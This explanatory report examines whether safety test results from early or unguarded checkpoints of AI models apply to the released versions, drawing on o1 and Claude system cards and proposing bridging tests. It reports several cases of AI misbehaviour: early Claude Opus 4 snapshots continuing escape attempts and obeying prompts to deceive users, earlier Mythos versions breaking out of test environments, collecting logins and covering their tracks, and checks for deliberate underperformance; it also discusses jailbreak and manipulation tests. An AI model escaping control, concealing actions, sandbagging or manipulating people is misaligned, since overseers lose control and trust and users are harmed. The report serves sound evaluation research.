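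Apollo is now unsure whether its advice was right or too cautious. It had not known what safety training or other protections Anthropic planned to add, and its tests were artificial, which made it hard to infer the risks to real users from the results. It now thinks it should have recommended investigating the cause and training the model further before deployment. The early snapshot did need more work, but testing it could not show whether the released model was fit to deploy.

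Anthropic compared early and final versions of Opus 4 on other behaviour as well, mostly without giving rates.

| Behaviour of Claude Opus 4 | Early snapshots | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying a prompt to deceive or harm an app's users | In almost every case | About as rare as in earlier Claude models |
| Continuing a harmful answer that the user has begun for it | A serious weakness | Slightly worse than earlier models |
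| Goals the model claims to have | Ranged from silly to malicious | Usually harmless |
| Continuing an escape attempt that it believes is under way | Present | Still largely present |
| Signs of deception in its reasoning during training | Rare | Rare |

The first of these changes was the largest. A typical test asked the model to run a medical advice app that sold sham treatments. Anthropic investigated and found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that included harmful system prompts. It did not think this was the only cause, and it had to change its training in several ways to solve the problem.

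In the escape scenarios, by contrast, Opus 4 would generally carry on with the plan if a prompt told it that it had already copied itself out of Anthropic's control. Ordinary training did little to discourage this, and Anthropic added targeted training only very late, so most of the problem remained at release. Late training can therefore change behaviour a great deal, but a developer cannot assume that it has fixed a particular problem without testing again.

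### Other comparisons without full figures

For a few other models, developers have described a change in behaviour without publishing the numbers needed to measure it. In the o1-preview card, OpenAI reported that people had written jailbreaks mostly against earlier versions of the model, and that the released version generally resisted them better. Part of this improvement may be an artefact, because testers keep the prompts that work on the version they are testing, and some of those prompts will fail on any other version, even one that is no safer. A fairer test would also have included new jailbreaks written against the released model.

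Claude Mythos Preview seems to have become less reckless as well as more skilled. *Overview: Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's card, reports that earlier versions broke out of restricted test environments, collected login details and covered up what they had done, and that the final model did these things much less often. It gives no rates, and the earlier versions may not include the checkpoint that AISI tested for hacking.

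Anthropic examined several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, but combined them in at least one check, which tested whether the model was deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's description of the sample as 1,000 test transcripts drawn at random from a mixture that included two partly trained snapshots and the final one. Combining them makes sense for finding out whether any version was deliberately underperforming, but it would show the effect of late training only if Anthropic also reported the results for each snapshot separately.

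## The argument for applying an earlier result to the released model

OpenAI applied the results of its earlier o1 tests to the released model on the grounds that the two versions shared a base model and differed only by "incremental post-training improvements". It reasoned similarly about GPT-5 in 2025, calling the results for one mode "strong proxies" for another.

These reasons are not enough by themselves. o1-preview was also "near-final" when OpenAI first tested it, and by release it could solve nearly 50% more software tasks. A complete carry-over argument would run like this:

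1. Testers got the earlier checkpoint to show close to its full ability, and it scored below the threshold by some margin.
2. The developer knows what it changed afterwards.
3. Changes of that kind cannot raise the ability by more than the margin.
4. So the released model is below the threshold too.

OpenAI described the changes and stated the conclusion, but it did not say how far below the threshold o1 had scored or how much the later training could have added.

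Take Heron, the invented chatbot whose helpful-only version answered 15 of 100 questions about a toxin correctly, against a threshold of 60. The margin is 45 points, which sounds like plenty for another month of training. But the margin also has to cover any ability that the testers failed to bring out:

score of the checkpoint + ability the testers missed + gain from later training < threshold

If better prompts would have raised Heron's score to 40, only 20 points are left to cover both later training and chance variation in the score.

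Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and aviation write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) describes a step called substitution, in which the writer replaces a claim about one object with a claim about a similar one. In the paper's example, a model fails tasks that involve finding software vulnerabilities, and the developer infers that it is bad at finding them in the real world. The developer must then argue separately that the tasks are realistic. A carry-over argument adds another substitution, replacing a claim about the released model with one about the checkpoint, so the developer must also argue that the two are similar.

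Goemans and colleagues also ask developers to list "defeaters", or reasons the evidence might not support the claim. The o1 card contains two serious ones. OpenAI described its preparedness results as a lower bound, and it blamed o1's weak hacking scores on a fault it then worked to fix.

### Lower and upper bounds

A low score from an early checkpoint is harder to apply to the released model than a high one, because test scores are only lower bounds on ability. If the checkpoint crosses a threshold, the developer can assume that the released model does too, unless later training removed the ability. If the checkpoint stays below the threshold, the developer still needs an upper bound on what the released model can do.

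OpenAI warned that its tests might have missed some abilities, and that people who used the model for weeks or months might get more out of it than its study participants did. The claim that the checkpoint had shown close to its full ability could still be true, because the gap between its measured and true ability could be small. But OpenAI gave no reason to think so, and METR's experience suggests that the gap can be large.

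METR judged that about 70% of o1's remaining failures on its computer tasks were probably spurious, even after it had adapted the scaffold. It had no information about the tool formats OpenAI had used in training. The model had also succeeded at a task that required it to work out an environment's hidden rules by experiment, which METR had never seen a public model do. METR had reached a similar view of o1-preview, which it had access to for less than a week. According to OpenAI's September card, METR thought few of that model's failures reflected fundamental limits and could not confidently put an upper bound on its abilities.

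Suppose an agent completes 40 of 100 tasks, and 42 of its 60 failures (70%) are spurious. METR has found with earlier models that a little effort fixes about half of such problems. If fixing half of the spurious failures let the agent complete those 21 tasks, its score would rise from 40% to 61%. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because fixing one problem often exposes another. Still, 21 points is more than o1-preview gained from its last training on any test for which OpenAI published both scores.

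Goemans and colleagues set a demanding standard for elicitation. Testers should keep improving the prompts, tools and extra training on practice tasks until they see no more spurious failures and further effort brings little improvement. They may stop earlier if the threat comes from unskilled attackers, who would not make such an effort. The developer must also consider whether the model is deliberately underperforming, though Goemans and colleagues thought 2024 models were very unlikely to be capable of this.

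METR's checkpoint clearly did not meet the standard in METR's tests. The 70% figure doesn't apply to OpenAI's tests because they used different tasks. OpenAI also knew its own tool formats, and it reported using custom training, scaffolds and prompts "where relevant". For hacking, though, OpenAI's explanation of the scores supports Mowshowitz's complaint about weak elicitation.

### The instruction-following problem

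According to OpenAI, the training between the two checkpoints worked on instruction-following, a weakness that had kept down o1's hacking scores, including its 13% at collegiate level. The claim that the changes could not matter much is therefore weakest for hacking.

Format alone can change a score a great deal. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule that extracts the final answer from a model's output on a set of school mathematics problems, and the score for the same output rose from 23% to 57%. This was one model on one test, but a model that learned to write its answers in the expected form could make a similar gain without learning any mathematics. In a hacking challenge, the equivalent would be learning to issue commands that the tools accept and to submit the hidden text in the right form.

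The unchanged base model is only modest reassurance, because post-training can add a great deal to a base model. OpenAI had used it to create o1's long reasoning. "Incremental" is also vague, since OpenAI did not publish how much data or computing power it used between the two checkpoints, or whether any of the new training involved programming or security tasks.

Poor elicitation and gains from late training are partly the same problem. If a checkpoint has the skills to break into a system but keeps sending malformed commands, good elicitation would reveal those skills during testing. Without it, later training may reveal them after testing has finished. Adding a full allowance for each would therefore count some of the ability twice. OpenAI could have reduced both uncertainties by briefly training the near-final checkpoint on the format of the hacking tasks and testing it again. The new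 score would have been a better guide to the released model than the 13% score.

Some training leaves other abilities almost unchanged. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares small Qwen3 models before and after training them to assess their own capabilities. Each checkpoint attempted every problem 32 times. Only 32 of the 4,848 comparisons on single problems showed a change after correction for the number of tests. All 32 were in coding, and none of the 1,960 comparisons in mathematics showed a change. A developer can therefore have good evidence that a particular kind of training has little effect on a particular ability. OpenAI had the opposite kind of evidence about instruction-following and hacking.

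### What supports OpenAI's conclusion

The low hacking rating may still well have been right. If better instruction-following had only raised the released o1 to the level of o1-preview, it would have solved about 25% of the collegiate challenges and 16% of the professional ones. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had rated o1-preview low, so o1 would probably have had to do clearly better than o1-preview to deserve a medium rating. The release rule would have blocked o1 only if it were rated high, two levels above low.

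A rating also does not have to change whenever a score does. OpenAI used its tests as "indicators". When a result reached or approached an indicator's threshold, the advisory group examined the evidence more closely before it decided on a rating. This makes small errors in a score less important, but a mistakenly low score may never prompt the closer examination.

Other tests of the same ability can also help. In tests by US AISI and UK AISI, an early version of o1 beat the best comparison model on public hacking challenges by ten points, a modest improvement. The institutes describe these findings as preliminary and partial. Because they used different tasks and a different set-up from OpenAI's, their results make it less likely that OpenAI had missed some enormous hacking ability. The results provide little evidence about the effect of later training, since the institutes had also tested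 an early version.

In biology, some of the margins were very small. On BioLP-Bench, which tests troubleshooting of laboratory protocols, the near-final o1 scored 33–34% and the average expert 38.4%. Late in training, o1-preview had gained almost 8 points on ProtocolQA, which tests a similar skill. A gain of that size on BioLP-Bench would have taken o1 past the average expert. On a multiple-choice test of practical knowledge that is hard to find in print, OpenAI reported that o1 already beat the median expert's 57%, but not the experts' consensus score of 80%.

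OpenAI based its medium rating for biology on non-experts' lack of hands-on laboratory skills, not on these margins, and better formatting would not give non-experts those skills. This is a stronger reason to carry the rating over than any of the scores, but written questions cannot test hands-on skills directly. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar mismatch with self-driving cars. California's reports of disengagements from automated driving can accurately record road tests without showing which company's cars are safer.

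### Working out a margin

Suppose a developer wants to estimate how much the released o1 improved on professional hacking challenges and has only o1-preview's results as a guide. That model's score rose from 2.5% to 7.3% between its near-final and final versions. The developer could apply this rise to o1's score of 13% in several ways. The results below are illustrations, not estimates of what o1 could do.

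| Assumed effect of late training | Calculation | Result for o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the same number of points | 13% + 4.8 points | About 18% |
| Multiplies the odds of success by the same factor | Odds of 0.149 × 3.07 | About 31% |
| Multiplies the score by the same factor | 13% × 2.92 | About 38% |

If the medium rating began at 30%, o1 would pass comfortably under the first assumption, narrowly fail under the second and clearly fail under the third. OpenAI published no such cut-off, so readers can't tell how large o1's margin was.

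None of these rules is obviously correct. Adding points assumes that a weak model and a stronger one gain equally, though the stronger one may have more near misses that a little training would turn into successes. Multiplying the score gives results above 100% for any model that starts higher than about 34%. It also gives no answer at collegiate level, where o1-preview scored zero both times. Working with odds keeps results below 100% but also gives no answer when both scores are zero.

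The inputs are also weak. A few extra solutions could account for all of o1-preview's rise, and OpenAI changed its hacking test between the September figures for o1-preview and the December figure for o1.

OpenAI's results on SWE-bench Verified allow a rough check. Adding o1-preview's late gain in percentage points to the near-final o1's 40.9% predicts a score of about 54%, while increasing the 40.9% by the same proportion predicts 60%. The version of o1 that OpenAI announced on 17 December scored 48.9%, so both rules overestimated the score. This is weak evidence, because that version had received more training than the 5 December release and OpenAI may have tested it differently. A developer can do better by comparing early and final scores across all its past models. It should choose the rule before it sees the new model's scores, or it will be tempted to pick the one that permits release.

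### How a bridging test works

A bridging test lets the developer measure the change between checkpoints instead of guessing at it. The developer first chooses the largest rise it can tolerate, such as 5 points. It then tests both checkpoints and checks whether the results rule out a rise that large.

This is stricter than looking for a significant difference and finding none. With ten questions, a developer would almost never find one, so it could pass such a check by testing very little. Singh, who studies whether compressed models perform as well as the originals, insists on the same distinction: failing to detect a difference does not prove that two models are equivalent. To test for equivalence properly, the tester must declare a margin in advance and show that the difference lies inside it. A safety team only needs to rule out a rise, so it can use half of Singh's two-sided test. The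 number of questions it needs is:

questions = (2.49 × spread ÷ rise to rule out)²

The 2.49 comes from the error rates the developer accepts. Here the developer accepts a 5% chance of passing a model whose score has risen by the full amount, and wants an 80% chance of passing a model that has not changed. If the checkpoints answer separate sets of questions, the spread is √(2p(1−p)), where p is the share of correct answers. If they answer the same questions, the spread is the square root of the share of questions that only one checkpoint gets right.

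The table gives the number of questions for scores near 50%, where the uncertainty is greatest.

| Rise to rule out | Separate questions, per checkpoint | Same questions, results differ on one fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | about 7,730 | about 3,090 |
| 5 points | about 1,240 | about 500 |
| 10 points | about 310 | about 125 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions needed. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing test results, warns that a 2-point gap is often within the noise even with a few thousand questions.

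Safety tests are usually much smaller. ProtocolQA has 108 questions, enough to rule out only rises larger than about 17 points if the two checkpoints answer separate samples of questions, or about 11 points if they answer the same questions and their results differ on a fifth of them. o1-preview's reported gain on this test was 7.9 points, so identical scores from two checkpoints would not rule out a late gain of that size.

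Using the same questions for each model is an easy improvement, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing models question by question where practical. Asking each question several times also helps. In one of the paper's examples, going from one answer per question to four halves the variance.

Two other complications raise the number of questions needed. First, the figures in the table assume that the later training changed nothing. If it added 2 points, the test has to distinguish 2 points from 5, and the number of shared questions rises from about 500 to nearly 1,400. Second, some questions are related, and ten questions about one laboratory protocol provide less information than ten about different protocols. On one reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error. A developer would need about nine times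 as many questions to make up for that.

Equal totals can also hide changes that matter. Singh examined 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The two scores were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the models had answered different questions correctly. A checkpoint that stopped correctly answering eight easy questions about a toxin and started correctly answering eight about crucial steps in making it would keep the same score. The developer should therefore check which answers changed as well as how many. Outsiders can do this only if the developer publishes the results for each question. In Singh's audit of 16 published equivalence claims, no developer or author had done so for the tasks the claim depended on, and none had declared a margin in advance. OpenAI did neither for its statement that the earlier o1 results remained applicable.

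The choice of margin can decide the outcome. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) reports on a fairness audit, repeated after about a year, of how GPT-4.1 treated company founders with different kinds of names and backgrounds. With a margin of 0.20 standard deviations, the tests ruled out a change that large in five of nine comparisons, but with a margin of 0.10 they ruled one out in none. If the auditors had picked the margin after seeing the results, they could have reported either stability or uncertainty from the same data.

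A developer should also check that its test works. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) builds on a method with two useful controls. One compares two samples from the same model, where any difference must be due to chance. The other compares versions with a known difference, which the test should detect. OpenAI could have used the near-final and final versions of o1-preview as the second control for its o1 bridging test. If the test had missed o1-preview's late gains, it would have been no use for o1.

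### Comparing the remedies

A bridging test is one of several ways to deal with a late change.

| Remedy | Main advantage | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retest everything | Needs no carry-over argument about training | Delays release until the slowest study ends | Poor elicitation |
| Retest a part | Takes little time if the tests are automated | Needs many questions | An ability outside the sample may change |
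| Keep a safety margin | Causes no delay | May trigger safeguards too early | Training may add more than expected |
| Test several snapshots and use the highest score | Protects against one unusually weak snapshot | Multiplies the testing | The released model may be stronger than all of them |

Retesting everything on the final weights is the most convincing remedy, and the only one that measures every tested ability in the model people will use. This is practical for automated tests, but studies with human experts would require either delaying the launch by weeks or finishing the model weeks earlier and not improving it in the meantime. Retesting also doesn't fix poor elicitation, because a developer can repeat the same clumsy test on the final weights.

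When a developer reruns a test on the released model, it should compare the new score with the threshold; it doesn't need to prove that the score stayed the same. OpenAI never published the number of professional hacking challenges, but suppose there were 60 and the released o1 again solved 13%. That result alone would make a true rate above about 20% unlikely. Comparing the earlier and released models on separate sets of challenges, to show that late training had added little, would be much less precise and could only rule out a rise of about 15 points.

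Bridging tests are more useful for studies that a developer cannot repeat. If a new checkpoint scores about the same as the old one on a large set of automated biology questions, an earlier study with human biologists probably still holds. This inference depends on the two tests measuring related skills. The new checkpoint might answer the same number of questions correctly but be much better at explaining a procedure to a beginner, which only a new study with people would reveal.

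A safety margin is the easiest remedy, and every carry-over argument needs one to some extent. Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds because outsiders may find better ways of using a model after its release. Points reserved for that risk cannot also cover the effects of later training. If Heron's developer reserves 20 of its 45 points for missed ability and another 15 for improvements that users discover, it has 10 left for later training. A bridging test with Heron's 100 questions could just about rule out a 10-point rise if both versions answered the same questions and no more than about 16 results differed.

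Using the highest score from several checkpoints helps when scores go up and down during training. It is also slightly cautious, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. If three equally able checkpoints each answered 100 questions and got about half right, the best score would on average be around 4 points above their true level. But no early checkpoint has been through the final training. For o1, the highest score among checkpoints that followed instructions poorly might still have been well below the released model's.

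The sensible approach is to combine these remedies according to how much work each test takes. Anthropic did roughly this for Claude Fable 5.1, when it ran automated biology tests on the final version and relied on an earlier snapshot for its human studies. For o1, the hacking challenges were the obvious tests to repeat, since they were automated and OpenAI knew why the checkpoint had done badly. OpenAI had much less reason to repeat the biology sessions, because the model's rating there depended on a lack of laboratory skill that late training was unlikely to change.

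### Keeping the argument valid as the model changes

The argument can be sound at launch and later fail, because developers keep training their models and users find better ways to prompt them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) takes the view, long established in other industries, that a safety case should remain defensible from development until after deployment.

To apply an earlier result to the released model, the developer has to say in advance which changes the argument covers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends listing which changes to the system or its use the safety case covers and which require a new version. In the paper's example, the developer allows for a year of improvements in prompting and scaffolds, and for further training that uses up to roughly 10% of the original computing power. The developer must prepare a new safety case once either limit is reached.

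A limit on computing power is much clearer than calling a change incremental, because staff can check whether they have exceeded it. But computing power is a poor measure of what post-training does. Anthropic left one dataset out of the training of an early Claude Opus 4 snapshot, and this contributed to the snapshot's willingness to obey harmful instructions in almost every case. A change that used very little computing power could also repair o1's command formatting and raise its hacking score. A better limit would combine computing power with the purpose of the training, so that any work on a weakness that had held down a dangerous-capability score would require a new test.

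The developer can also name events that force a review. *Safety cases for frontier AI* suggests regular reviews as well as reviews triggered by events such as a new jailbreak or a significant improvement after deployment. Goemans and colleagues want developers to attach two protocols to the safety case, one for revising it when circumstances change and one for taking the model offline quickly if it fails. They acknowledge that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. A developer that publishes the weights cannot withdraw the model, so it needs a larger margin from the start.

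Keeping all this up to date is hard. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points to the constant flow of new evidence, the difficulty of revising an argument automatically when a model's behaviour changes, and the lack of common standards. Developers have to track versions of the evidence as well as of the model, which OpenAI did not do clearly in its o1 card even on launch day.

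Carry-over arguments about capability also become harder to make as models improve. AISI wrote that capability tests were sufficient for certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, because existing models lacked the necessary abilities. A developer can tolerate an old checkpoint, mediocre elicitation and a small set of questions when a model is far below a threshold, but it has little room for these weaknesses near the threshold, where a bridging test also needs far more questions. It may then be easier to assume that the model has crossed the threshold, as Anthropic did for Claude Sonnet 5 and known biological and chemical weapons. An outdated low score then can't lead to an unsafe release, but the developer must show that the safeguards work on the system it deploys.

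## Tests run on models without their final safeguards

OpenAI's near-final o1 differed from the released model because the company kept training it. Developers also deliberately test versions that lack the safeguards they plan to ship. Such a test is usually better evidence of what a model can do than a test of the released model, but it is not evidence that the safeguards work.

### Why developers take the safeguards off

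Refusals can hide a model's capabilities, because most capability tests count them as failures. For its o1-preview card, OpenAI had 44 biology experts compare its models' answers to questions about creating biological threats with answers by human experts. The pre-mitigation o1-preview beat the human answer for accuracy 72% of the time. OpenAI published no overall figure for the post-mitigation version, because it consistently refused at certain stages of the process.

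Filters outside the model can also cause tests to underestimate its ability, even on harmless work. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, points to a gap in Anthropic's results for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights. Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because its cybersecurity safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking.

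Safeguards can also fail if someone finds a jailbreak, or steals the weights and trains the refusals away. The developer may loosen the safeguards for customers it has vetted, as Anthropic does with Mythos. Testing the model without safeguards estimates how much harm would be possible in those cases.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group gave o1-preview the same risk ratings with and without its safety mitigations, so the release did not depend on the model's refusals. But a low score from a version without safeguards is reassuring only if that version is at least as capable as the released one, and OpenAI's 2024 scores show that this isn't always true.

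### Comparing scores before and after mitigation

OpenAI ran many of its tests on o1-preview and o1-mini, a smaller, faster model released alongside it, both before and after adding safeguards. The "after" scores for o1-preview come from its near-final checkpoint.

| Test | o1-preview before | o1-preview after | o1-mini before | o1-mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MakeMePay: talks another model into giving it money | 25.8% | 11.6% | 14.8% | 0.7% |
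| MakeMeSay: tricks another model into saying a codeword | 49.8% | 49.0% | 48.1% | 38.9% |
| ChangeMyView: persuasiveness percentile against human writers | 75.7 | 81.8 | 68.4 | 69.5 |
| Political messages: preferred to GPT-4o's | 48.8% | 53.9% | 48.3% | 46.8% |
| Looking up a published genetic sequence online | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Multiple-choice questions from OpenAI's hiring interviews | 80.4% | 76.8% | 73.7% | 77.3% |

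The MakeMePay results fit the usual assumption that a model scores higher without its final safeguards. In this test, one model plays a con artist trying to get money from GPT-4o, which plays a person who has just received $100. Across 1,000 conversations, the pre-mitigation o1-preview obtained a payment more than twice as often as the post-mitigation version. The gap is about eight standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. OpenAI attributed it mainly to refusals by the post-mitigation version.

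The amounts of money support this explanation. The pre-mitigation model collected 4.6% of the $100,000 on offer, or about $18 for each conversation in which it was paid. The post-mitigation model collected 3.2%, or about $28 per paid conversation. It got money less often but no less each time, as expected if safety training had made the model less willing to run the con without reducing its skill. A few large payments could also have produced the higher average.

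MakeMeSay is a useful comparison because OpenAI designed this word game to measure manipulation without breaking any of its policies, so a model has no reason to refuse to play. The two versions of o1-preview did about equally well. But o1-mini's score fell nine points between versions, so its safety training may have affected more than its willingness to answer.

The assumption fails on ChangeMyView. OpenAI took posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, had its models write replies, and asked people to rate how persuasive the models' replies and human replies were. A model's percentile score is the chance that a random reply from it gets a higher rating than a random human reply. The version with mitigations scored about six points higher than the version without them. It also did better in a separate test of writing political messages, where people chose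 between a model's message and GPT-4o's, so the difference on ChangeMyView was probably not a fluke.

The difference between o1-preview's scores before and after mitigation did not affect the rating, since OpenAI described clearly superhuman persuasion as a score above the 95th percentile. But if the cut-off had been the 80th percentile, testing only the pre-mitigation version would have put o1-preview on the wrong side of it.

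The most extreme result came from the sequence lookup, in which the model had to find a particular sequence in a public archive and report its beginning. The post-mitigation o1-preview succeeded in all ten runs and the pre-mitigation version in none. Such a split would almost never happen if the two were equally good at the task. But this was only one task, and the same obstacle may have caused all ten failures.

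### How safety training can go with a higher score

OpenAI gave its pre-mitigation models different post-training, so the two models in each row of the table may differ in many ways besides how often they refuse requests.

If the launch candidate had more training in following instructions and writing, it could have become more persuasive and more reliable with tools while learning to refuse. The ChangeMyView raters judged finished prose, so better writing alone might account for six points. OpenAI did not publish enough about the two training procedures to confirm this.

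Results on the lookup task can depend heavily on the tools. The post-mitigation o1-preview succeeded in every run with OpenAI's own set-up, but the same weights failed all ten runs when OpenAI used a web-browsing set-up built by an outside company, Ranger. The pre-mitigation version's score of zero may also reflect trouble with the set-up, so it does not show that the model lacked the ability to search an archive.

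Which version is stronger can also change during training. On SWE-bench Verified, the pre-mitigation o1-preview beat the near-final checkpoint but not the final model.

A developer can check whether the unguarded version is weaker by giving both versions tasks that neither has any reason to refuse. Suppose the makers of Heron, the invented chatbot whose helpful-only version answered 15 of 100 toxin questions correctly, also ask both versions 200 harmless chemistry questions. If the released version gets 70% right and the helpful-only version gets 55%, the helpful-only version is worse at chemistry, and its toxin score is probably too low. If both get about 70%, the toxin score is much easier to trust.

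A rough check of this kind suggests that the pre-mitigation o1-preview was a decent stand-in for the released model in cybersecurity but a somewhat weak one in biology, where OpenAI relied on it for most of its work with human experts.

A cleaner method is to make the helpful-only version by briefly training the final weights to stop refusing, so that the two versions share nearly all of their training. The developer should still run the harmless questions, because even brief retraining can damage other skills.

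### How unguarded the unguarded version was

It also matters whether the test version answers harmful requests. OpenAI's pre-mitigation models often didn't give harmful answers, even though they lacked the launch safety training. OpenAI's standard test of requests for forbidden content had twelve categories of results. The pre-mitigation o1-preview avoided unsafe answers at least 86% of the time in eleven of them, and 57% of the time in the other, a category of sexual content. The pre-mitigation o1-mini avoided unsafe answers at least 98% of the time in every category, about as often as the version OpenAI released.

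Some of these safe answers may have been harmless replies rather than refusals. Even so, "pre-mitigation" in 2024 clearly meant something different from "helpful-only" today.

A test version that still refuses some requests may score below its actual capability. The pre-mitigation o1-preview got money from GPT-4o in 25.8% of conversations, but it may have declined to try in some of the others. If so, a true helpful-only version would have scored higher. A developer can show whether refusals affected the score by reporting how often the test version refused during the dangerous-capability test itself. If Heron answers 15 of 100 questions correctly, its success rate on the questions it tried is 15% if it refused none and 50% if it refused 70.

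OpenAI tested whether its models could acquire resources by themselves, using computer tasks such as setting up a server or renting a graphics processor. The post-mitigation o1-preview often refused a subtask that involved imitating OpenAI's own API. For its chart, OpenAI used whichever version, pre- or post-mitigation, had the higher pass rate on each task. OpenAI said it did this to make the chart easier to read, but it is also a practical way to prevent one version's weak result from hiding the other's stronger one.

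### Jailbreaks written for an earlier version

Developers often gather some of their evidence about safeguards before the safeguards are finished.

Between early August and mid-September 2024, jailbreak testers had access to snapshots of o1-preview at different stages of training and "mitigation maturity". OpenAI found that the later o1-preview resisted their attacks better when they were replayed, but this is weak evidence of progress because the testers wrote most of the attacks against earlier versions.

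Replaying attacks that worked on an early version of a model makes almost any later version look safer. Suppose that one in ten of the prompts skilled testers write against either the early or the final version of Heron will work. The testers write 1,000 prompts against the early version and keep the 100 that succeed. Half of these exploit weaknesses that both versions share. The rest worked because of some quirk in the early version, or by luck, since a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. When the company replays the 100 prompts on the final version, only 50 work, and Heron seems to have become twice as safe. But if the testers wrote 1,000 new prompts against the final version, 100 of those would work.

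Replaying the attacks on the early version too is a control that takes little extra work. If only 80 of the 100 work the second time, luck accounts for 20 points of the apparent improvement. This control reduces the error but does not remove it, because the fall from 80 to 50 would still combine any real progress with the loss of the early version's quirks.

Training on the attacks makes the problem worse. A company that adds the 100 successful prompts to its safety training may produce a model that resists all of them but fails against slightly different attacks. OpenAI did not say whether it had trained o1-preview on the attacks it later replayed.

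OpenAI's comparison with GPT-4o avoids part of this bias, because the testers had not chosen their prompts for success against either GPT-4o or the final o1-preview. The final o1-preview was more likely than GPT-4o to share the weaknesses they had found, since it was closely related to the versions they had attacked, but it still did better. Unless OpenAI had trained it on these particular prompts, this is fair evidence of a real advantage over GPT-4o.

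The same card includes a test in which the attacks adapted to the model. Automated methods started with requests the model had refused and searched for versions it would answer.

| Share of attacks resisted | o1-preview | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of jailbreaks from human testers | 96% | 95% |
| Automated attacks that adapted to the model | 44% | 15% |

The two tests used different requests, so the fall from 96% to 44% does not precisely measure how much adaptation helps attackers. The comparison between the models is more informative, because it shows that the fixed set of old attacks missed a large difference in safety. o1-preview and o1-mini looked equally safe on that set, but o1-preview resisted adaptive attacks nearly three times as often as o1-mini.

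Testing the final system with new attacks can also reveal weaknesses introduced by later training, and it can cover parts of the product that did not exist when the old attacks were written. With o1, OpenAI let software developers attach their own message to every user prompt, which it had not allowed with o1-preview. Replaying jailbreaks from o1-preview could not have revealed weaknesses in how o1 handled these developer messages. OpenAI recognised that the messages might get around o1's guardrails, so it trained the model to give system messages priority over them and built new tests for conflicts between the two. o1 did better than GPT-4o on all but one of these tests. In that test, the model was instructed never to write a certain phrase, and a developer message tried to trick it into doing so. o1 followed the instruction 70% of the time, compared with 82% for GPT-4o.

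The released o1 could also read images, unlike o1-preview. When OpenAI tested harmful requests that combined text and images, o1 responded safely 96% of the time and GPT-4o 99%. Attacks collected from o1-preview would again not have covered these requests.

Replaying old attacks is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and will expose a model that has lost a protection it used to have. Many successful attacks are strong evidence of a problem, but a low success rate doesn't show how the model would handle an attacker who is working on it now.

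### Anthropic's use of several versions for Claude Opus 4.6

By 2026, Anthropic was testing several versions of a model, so it did not have to guess which was the most capable. Its dangerous-capability tests of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, covered several snapshots with ordinary safety training, several helpful-only snapshots and the final release candidate. For tests in which the model acts as an agent, Anthropic ran each snapshot several times.

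Some snapshots did better on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests and others on hacking or autonomous work, a pattern Anthropic had also seen in earlier Claude 4 models. Anthropic therefore counted every snapshot's scores in its capability assessment, and many of the dangerous-capability results in the card are from whichever snapshot scored highest.

Applied to the o1-preview results, this rule would have given 25.8% for MakeMePay, from the pre-mitigation version, and the 81.8th percentile for ChangeMyView and 100% for the sequence lookup, both from the post-mitigation version. A developer that tests enough versions can use the rule without a theory of how safety training affects persuasion or tool use. The combined result may describe a model somewhat more capable than any that exists.

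Including the release candidate also partly answers the objection that earlier snapshots haven't had the final training. But the release candidate may refuse dangerous questions. A helpful-only snapshot answers them, but if Anthropic made it before the last stage of training, it may lack skills that the release candidate has. In that case, no version would show the released model's full ability on questions the release candidate refuses, and the highest score could still be too low. A helpful-only version made from the final weights would avoid this problem.

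Anthropic's check for deliberate underperformance, which Mowshowitz quotes, covered a helpful-only version as well as ordinary snapshots. This was sensible, because a model may still underperform deliberately after its refusals are removed.

Taking the highest score across snapshots does not make a test informative once it has become too easy. On automated AI research, Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the thresholds below which Anthropic could rule out the need for its stricter ASL-4 safeguards from scores alone. Anthropic still ruled out that need, but mainly based on staff impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks and a survey of its employees, so it no longer mattered much which snapshot had done best on the benchmark.

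### Recent tests without production safeguards

Anthropic's influence-campaign tests measure whether a model can plan and run a covert campaign to sway opinion, with simulated people as the targets. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic reported that the fully trained model refused and that a helpful-only version fell well short of running such an operation on its own. The two kinds of claim work together here, because the helpful-only result suggests that the model would still fall well short if someone got past its refusals.

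The part of this argument about capability weakened within weeks. In September, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. The company called the result inconclusive, because the test seemed to have become too easy and because fooling simulated people is different from fooling real ones. Claude Opus 5.5 was released three weeks later, and a helpful-only version of it was slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1 and more capable than Opus 5.

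Anthropic also found that Opus 5.5 handled conversations about influence operations worse than Opus 5 had. The newer model was therefore more capable of this kind of harm and less reliable at avoiding it, so preventing the harm depended more on the other safeguards.

Anthropic also tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards used in production, both when writing software in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and when operating a computer. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. It was also the most willing to help with harmless security work and with tasks that have both good and bad uses, so its lower refusal rate may partly be a side effect of reducing unnecessary refusals.

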